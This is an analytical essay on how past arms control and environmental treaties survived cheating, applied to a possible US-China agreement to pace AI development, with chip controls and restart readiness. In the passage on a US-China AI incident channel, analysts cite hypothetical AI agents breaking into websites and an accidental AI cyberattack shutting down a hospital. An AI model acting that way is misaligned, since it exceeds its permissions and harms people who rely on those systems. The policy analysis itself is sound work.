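The other parties kept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and changed the inspections. In 1992, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reaffirmed its right to demand special inspections at undeclared places and told countries to submit designs for new nuclear plants much earlier. In 1997, it approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, wider access at short notice, and the right to take environmental samples. Tiny particles of uranium or plutonium in these samples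 can reveal past nuclear work. More than 140 countries have since brought an Additional Protocol into force, but the protocol binds only countries that accept it.

North Korea was an early test of stronger nuclear inspections. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992, when it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Within months, samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times since 1989. In early 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

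North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty just before it took effect, and in October 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two safer reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. Inspectors watched the plants, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors that would have produced much more plutonium. But it also sought another route to a bomb through uranium enrichment, and the United States confronted it about this in October 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

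Inspectors found evidence that North Korea was cheating more than 13 years before its first bomb test, but other governments failed to stop it. They did not use force, partly because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and neither economic pressure nor aid produced a lasting deal. Japan and South Korea still kept their promises not to build nuclear weapons. American protection made this easier, so the treaty alone doesn't explain their restraint.

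### Warships, nerve agents and New START

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s ended mainly through open withdrawal. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited battleships to 35,000 tons and heavy cruisers to 10,000. Several navies built cruisers that were too heavy, and Britain got good evidence of this in 1936, when the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar. The excess weight had little effect. Japan did much more damage to the limits by giving notice of withdrawal in December 1934 and leaving two years later. It had started designing the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, while the limits still applied, and began construction in 1937. Preparing during the notice period gave Japan a head start without breaching the treaties.

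Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and international inspectors supervised their removal and destruction. In April 2017, another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the convention's inspectors found Syria responsible. The inspections had removed most of the danger from the declared stocks, but Syria had either kept some of its sarin or made more. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 but kept the convention in force.

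New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows that a limit can hold for a while without inspectors. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits.

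New START's limits largely held. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes an American assessment with "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the same government report as saying that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. A few extra warheads would have made little difference to arsenals of that size, and neither government treated them as a reason for an arms race.

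New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, but the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* says the United States never responded. The association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* says Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov announced a week later that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. RFE/RL reported that an American official told a Washington audience he knew of no informal agreement.

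The United States and Russia can both add warheads to missiles they already have. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could "sprint ahead" if the Americans began to expand, as Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports. Spare capacity to respond can therefore reassure a country that complies, but its rival can use the same kind of capacity to break out of the limits. At their summit in November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to discuss nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that they set no timetable and did not mention a deal to reduce their arsenals.

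### An ozone-destroying gas

A case under the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, turned out better. Countries agreed to end worldwide production of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Governments reported their own production, while scientists independently measured the gas in the air.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Somebody was probably making the gas again. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced between 40% and 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. China cracked down on illegal producers, and global emissions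 fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019.

The breach lasted about six years before scientists discovered it, roughly as long as several of the military cases, but it was much easier to reverse. Foam manufacturers broke the rule to save money, and the Chinese government had no strategic reason to protect them. Substitutes were available, and although the extra emissions delayed the ozone layer's recovery, other countries' restraint still had a benefit. Distant stations can also measure the gas in the air without anyone entering a factory. Secret AI training uses electricity and produces heat, but it leaves no trace as distinctive as the gas.

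### Why some limits survived

| Case | Breach began | Others found out | What happened to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1989 | Still in force, without inspections |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | By about 1980 | 1983 | Lasted until the American withdrawal in 2002 |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Mid-2000s | Suspicion in 2008, formal finding in 2014 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Early 1980s | 1991 | Survived, with stronger inspections |
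| North Korea's plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | Survived, but North Korea left in 2003 |
| CFC-11 | About 2012 | 2018 | Survived, and emissions fell |

The starting dates of secret programmes are approximate, but even those discovered soonest had run for around three years. All of them would have been discovered too late for the 12-month response window in Gan's example of an AI pause. The compliant countries could tolerate the delay because the cheater's gain was small, slow to arrive, or both.

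Among these breaches, North Korea's had the largest lasting military effect because it gave a poor country a nuclear deterrent against much stronger enemies. Iraq might have achieved something similar if it hadn't invaded Kuwait and provoked the war that exposed its nuclear programme. That discovery was lucky, as was the defection that exposed the Soviet biological laboratories. The Soviet programme could have killed enormous numbers of people, but it did not protect the Soviet Union from American nuclear retaliation.

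Inspection helped most in North Korea in 1992 and in Iraq after its defeat. It played no part in the survival of the biological weapons ban. Satellites were enough to find the Krasnoyarsk radar because it was enormous and took years to build. It is harder to tell whether inspection mattered in the case of Russia's 9M729 missile. Russia began cheating after the inspectors had left, so they may have deterred it earlier, but they looked only at bases and one factory and might not have noticed a new missile at a test range.

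Spare capacity did more than inspection to protect the United States from the Soviet and Russian breaches. The United States could wait six years for an admission about the radar because its submarines would survive any attack, and it could tolerate the 9M729 missile for a while because it had other missiles. In an AI race, if a follower broke the limits, the leader's spare capacity would shrink as the follower caught up. The leader could preserve some by keeping chips and staff ready to resume research.

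The record suggests that one breach does not immediately end everyone's restraint. The INF Treaty did eventually end, but only five years after the United States declared a violation. Waiting that long would be dangerous if the cheater could gain a decisive lead in one year.

### What is missing from the record

These cases are a poor sample because governments mostly sign limits they can live with. Rivals reach few inspected agreements at all, and the limits they do sign are likely to be the ones where a breach would hurt least. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that countries often comply because a treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway. The United States, for example, decided to give up biological weapons before the convention. If AI turns out to be decisive, a limit on it would require much more,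 and the survival of the older treaties would be weak evidence that an AI limit could survive cheating too.

Cheating that nobody discovered is also missing from the record, which makes discovery look quicker than it is. Suppose inspectors would take ten years on average to find a breach, with the same chance of success every month. After ten years they would have found 63% of the breaches, in an average of 4.2 years each. A historian who knew only about those breaches would think the inspectors were more than twice as fast as they were.

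Other gaps in the record make treaties look worse than they were, because historians write much more about violations than about years of compliance. The INF Treaty is famous for Russia's 9M729 missile, but both sides did destroy their old missiles. The 9M729 replaced only part of what Russia had given up, and it came more than 20 years later.

Accusations are a poor measure of how many violations actually occurred. In a January 1984 study, the White House accused the Soviet Union of violating five treaty provisions and of "almost certainly" or "probably" violating four more. The Federation of American Scientists replied that few of the charges, if any, could be proven. Five years later the Soviet government admitted the violation at Krasnoyarsk, so the sceptics had been too doubtful about at least one charge. Annual American compliance reports have the same weakness as that study, because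 they record what one interested government believes and is willing to publish.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) compare countries inside and outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty over several decades, and try to adjust for countries with little interest in nuclear weapons being more likely to join. They find that members were less likely to pursue the weapons even after this adjustment. This is better evidence than a handful of famous cases, and it suggests that the treaty itself had some effect.

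The finding still depends on the accuracy of estimates of each country's interest in the bomb, which nobody can observe directly. Most of the treaty's members also could not realistically have built one, and many had powerful allies to protect them. An AI agreement would need to restrain the United States and China, the two countries most able to break it, and neither has a stronger ally to protect it if the other cheats.

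## Penalties, incentives and readiness after a breach

If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, the other would have to respond itself. It could start by asking about the breach privately and, at the extreme, could attack the cheater's data centres.

### From a private question to a race

The stronger responses are generally harder to undo and do more damage if nobody has cheated:

| Response | Speed | Cost | Reversibility | If the alarm is false |
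|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private challenge | Days | Very low, though it may reveal a source | Complete | Little harm |
| Demanded inspection | Weeks | Staff time and some exposed secrets | High, except for what inspectors learn | Inspectors clear the site |
| Matched steps | Weeks | Part of the safety benefit | Good if the steps are small | The honest rival sees a real breach and may answer it |
| Trade and chip restrictions | A day to order, months to take full effect | Lost sales and retaliation | Partial | The honest rival loses trade and trusts the agreement less |
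| Resumed development | Weeks or months | Most of the safety benefit | Poor | A race starts for no reason |
| Disabling data centres | Hours, after long preparation | Possibly a war | None | An unprovoked attack on a nuclear power |

A private challenge lets the other government explain itself, or stop without admitting anything. The challenge needs a deadline, because Moscow answered several such challenges over arms treaties with years of denial.

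An inspection can make a government much more confident that a rival has cheated. In the earlier example with 200 possible sites, about 14% of alarms were real, and a positive inspection raised the probability of a real breach to 94%. At 14%, a response is worthwhile only if it does at least six times as much good after a real breach as harm after a false alarm. At 94%, it can be worthwhile even if the harm after a false alarm would be 15 times the good after a real breach. Privately asking the rival about an alarm is easily worthwhile at 14%, but restarting a dangerous race probably isn't.

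A matching response suits small breaches. If a rival trains a model twice the agreed size, the other country can train one just as large, explain why, and offer to return to the limit when the rival does. This removes the rival's advantage and preserves the agreement, as long as the rival believes the offer.

Officials can restrict exports quickly, but deciding to act can take much longer. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department letter restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the model offline within a day, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. By contrast, the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for tighter chip rules for months while Chinese companies kept using the loopholes. The rule came out on 16 November. It covers foreign data centres that rent large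 amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and it requires licences for chip exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. After a breach, months of argument could use up most of the time available to respond, so an agreement would do better to name the restrictions in advance.

China can retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points to its controls on rare earths, used in guided missiles and drones, and to the many Chinese components in American data centres. McFaul writes in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a complete economic break would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Cutting off all trade would also remove a restraint on China, because trade, he adds, gives Chinese leaders something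 to lose by starting a war.

Lifting a restriction may not restore the trade it stopped. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes how Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China last winter. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million, but their government indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that by November, Bessent was complaining of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips. Future restrictions will hurt China less as it replaces more American chips.

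Resuming development can deny a cheater its lead, if the cheater believes the other side would rather race than wait. Researchers can stop again after a false alarm, but they will still know what they discovered in the meantime.

### Threats to disable data centres

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the harshest of these responses, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might quietly corrupt its training runs, then attack its power or cooling systems, and finally bomb its data centres. Fear of sabotage is supposed to keep every country from trying. The threat doesn't depend on a treaty, so it could restrain a country that had refused to sign one.

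It is hard to say what should trigger sabotage. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the rival gains a decisive advantage. AI takes over AI research gradually, so there is no obvious moment to strike. Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold even though both had examined its internal evidence, and a foreign intelligence agency would know far less.

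The threat of sabotage is also strongest against a few enormous data centres that are easy to find. Ten hidden sites of 1,000 chips each would be much harder to hit, and a copy of the model could survive the destruction of the chips that trained it. A government that feared an attack would have a reason to spread its chips across many sites and refuse to declare them, since a list of declared sites could help an attacker choose targets. Threatening sabotage could therefore make inspections harder to negotiate.

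Even limited sabotage could become hard to control. If sabotage makes a training run fail, the owners may blame a software bug and miss the warning. An attack on a power station would be easier to notice but might also cut power to a hospital. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an act of war against a nuclear power.

The leader has the most to fear from these threats. Scher and Thiergart imagine an American company building AI that can do almost all remote work, at a time when the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless development slows. To avoid war, the two governments agree to let China monitor American AI, and perhaps to give it older models or a share of the economic gains. The United States accepts most of the inspections despite being far ahead.

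*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States would benefit from showing visible restraint, because a preventive war with a close competitor would be extremely damaging. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a war is especially plausible if a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. A leading country could make that promise more believable by letting a rival check what it is building. Sabotage may still have some value as a last resort against a huge, unmistakable breakout, but it is far too dangerous as a routine penalty because so many alarms would be false.

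### What China has said and agreed

Chinese officials treated Amodei's first essay mainly as an attempt to hold China back. Besides calling for a slowdown, he had asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Korea Times, 2026, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*). The blogger Alberto wrongly attributes the "playbook" remark to Xi.

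Guo also said that all parties should work together on AI, so he seems to object more to the restrictions on China than to slower development. Xi made a related complaint in July, when he said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

People disagree about whether China is racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race. Alibaba's announced roadmap to superintelligence is evidence against his view, though a company's plans aren't necessarily its government's.

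At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warnings about serious incidents. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests starting with AI agents that break into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Either government could also use the channel to privately challenge the other over a suspected breach of an agreement on the pace of AI development, but no such agreement exists yet.

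*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in September. On 10 November, Bessent spoke only of exchanging "best practices" for testing models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik.

At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Presidents Xi and Trump agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Xi told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the presidents also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. That claim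 needs better evidence, because the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions only the military promise.

None of these agreements limits the pace of development. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks Beijing's aim in the summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking" (Head Topics, *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so tariffs may compete with AI for their attention.

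### Chip controls as a threat and a bargain

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling, which means deliberately holding back a rival's progress, most obviously by limiting its access to chips. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that Washington would drop the threat if China slowed down too.

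Aarne and Petrie's payoffs from earlier show when this might work. Cooperation is worth 1, winning a race 1.5 and losing 0, and a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. A country that thinks it has a 20% chance of winning expects 0.27 from racing, so it would accept an even deal, worth 1, without any threats. But if a deal would leave it permanently in second place, and it valued that at only 0.1, it would refuse and race.

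Throttling is more useful against a government that expects to win. With these payoffs, a country refuses an even deal if it puts its chance of winning above 74%, and losing chips could lower that estimate. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said in remarks reported by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Believing it can catch up is much weaker than believing it has a 74% chance of winning, but China could still prefer to race if it valued winning more than these payoffs assume.

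The same pressure could make the United States less interested in a deal, and a very effective threat could make it unwilling to agree to one. If throttling raised the American chance of winning from 80% to 90%, the United States would prefer an even deal only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at above 26%, up from 17%.

The United States also can't threaten China with restrictions it has already imposed. If it uses every available control to widen its lead, it can still offer to lift some of them, but the offer will only work if China believes it. China can apply pressure of its own through raw material licences and antitrust investigations, and Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the American decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip as partly an acknowledgement of that pressure.

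The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* supports narrow talks alongside heavy pressure, on the grounds that Beijing is not very willing to make or keep strong commitments on AI safety. On this view, relaxing chip controls would give up an advantage in exchange for promises that China might break. Pressure doesn't prevent every agreement. The new chip rule came out three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the presidents still agreed on human control of military decisions, though that promise required very little of either country.

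MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, fears that each restriction provokes another. The United States now uses export controls to decide who may use its best models, and China is moving towards keeping its own strongest models closed. Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws allow American surveillance. Washington is moving towards blocking Chinese models. MacCarthy sees the official dialogue as a way out of this cycle for both sides.

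Pressure and cooperation can work together if China knows what it must do to end the pressure. Amodei's wish to widen the American lead gives China reason to suspect that the chip controls would remain even if China slowed down. The United States could instead offer to sell more chips for use at declared sites once inspections had begun, and cut off supply after a confirmed breach.

Selling China more chips would shorten its catch-up time, so the United States would rely more heavily on inspectors. The United States already attaches conditions to such sales, requiring outside testing of H200 chips bound for China and capping their number. But Esposito and Sergi report Chinese concerns about the tracking features of Nvidia's hardware. China would more readily accept equipment that both countries had designed.

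### Readiness to restart

A country that stops its own research can keep itself ready to resume as insurance against cheating. It needs at least four things:

- **Secured model weights.** A rival that stole the leader's best model could close much of the gap overnight, leaving the leader no time to restart.
- **Reserve compute.** The leader needs chips it can quickly move to research, perhaps from customer services, and contracts that allow the move.
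- **Continued safety work.** Better safety methods make a resumed race less dangerous, so the threat to resume is easier to believe.
- **A restart plan with a tested delay.** The plan says who can order a restart and which work comes first. A drill on permitted work could show how long the first steps really take.

An untested restart plan could be badly wrong. If each month of delay shortens an agreement by about four months, as in Gan's main example, a country that promised to restart in one month but needed three would shorten the agreement by about eight months. OpenAI's start of its largest planned training run in August, after a short delay, is weak evidence about restarting after a year, when staff may have left and equipment may have changed.

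Readiness also makes it easier to cheat. Suppose a ready country needs half a month to restart and an unready one needs six months. Inspectors notice a breach four months after the cheater starts preparing. The other country then begins its own restart immediately, and the cheater continues.

| Cheater | Honest country | Cheater's head start |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Ready | 4 months |
| Ready | Unready | 9.5 months |
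| Unready | Ready | None; the honest country starts 1.5 months earlier |
| Unready | Unready | 4 months |

The cheater gets the same head start whether both sides are ready to restart or both are unready. But if both are unready, inspectors find the breach two months before any forbidden research begins, which leaves time for a challenge or an inspection. If both are ready, the cheater has already done 3.5 months of research by the time the breach is found. Two governments that trusted their inspectors might therefore prefer that both be slow to restart. However, each would be safer if it were the faster of the two, and each would suspect the other of preparing in secret.

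The two countries could reduce this danger by making a fast restart impossible to hide. For example, each could keep its reserve chips at declared sites, under seals and cameras that the other monitors. Restarting would mean breaking the seals, which would alert the other country almost immediately. Each could also let the other watch its drills. The reserve would be expensive, because sealed chips would earn nothing and couldn't be used for safety research. The arrangement also wouldn't help against a rival whose secret programme used undeclared chips.

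Secured weights and safety research add much less to the danger of a breakout than reserve compute does. An agreement could therefore encourage secured weights and safety research without limit, while keeping the two countries' reserve compute roughly equal.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has combined many of these parts in a single scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor, calls a joint system of AI regulation the plan's linchpin.

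In the scenario, the two countries make their agreement in 2029. According to Gan's summary, they keep developing AI for several years, pause in 2035 when it reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Researchers use the time to work on alignment. Life still changes very quickly, and Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s.

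The plan depends on tracking chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief online summary, says the two countries would track 98.5% of chips at audited sites. The remaining 1.5% is close to the most the group thinks a competent Chinese effort could hide. According to the summary, the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and the plan assumes that untrackable computing will not become feasible for ten years. If those ten years began with the deal, they would end in 2039, shortly before the restart.

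Plan A handles the problem of permanent second place better than a simple freeze would. Under it, "multiple companies across multiple countries" would develop AI slowly (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026), so Chinese companies could keep advancing too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would instead halt dangerous advances until they can proceed safely. A halt would leave fewer new methods for a secret project to copy, but it would also preserve any lead one country had when the halt began.

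Because declared compute keeps growing under Plan A, each country would have a large reserve of compute that it could use to respond to a breach or to commit one. The five-year pause is the most doubtful part of the plan. It is more than three times as long as a pause could last in Gan's main example. It would need much slower growth in compute, much better monitoring, or governments that wanted the pause more than Gan assumes. Six years of joint inspections before 2035 might improve monitoring and strengthen governments' desire for the pause. The outcome would also depend on how large a lead is decisive, which nobody knows for AI at the level of top human experts.

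Some critics reject the plan's premise. Semafor reports that advocates of faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But someone who doubts that destruction is inevitable can still want time to test AI at that level. Political support is a more immediate problem, since Trump opposes slowing down and the plan's date would probably leave the decision to his successor. Still, if the equipment takes up to two years to develop, work would have to begin by about 2027 for it to be ready for a deal in 2029.
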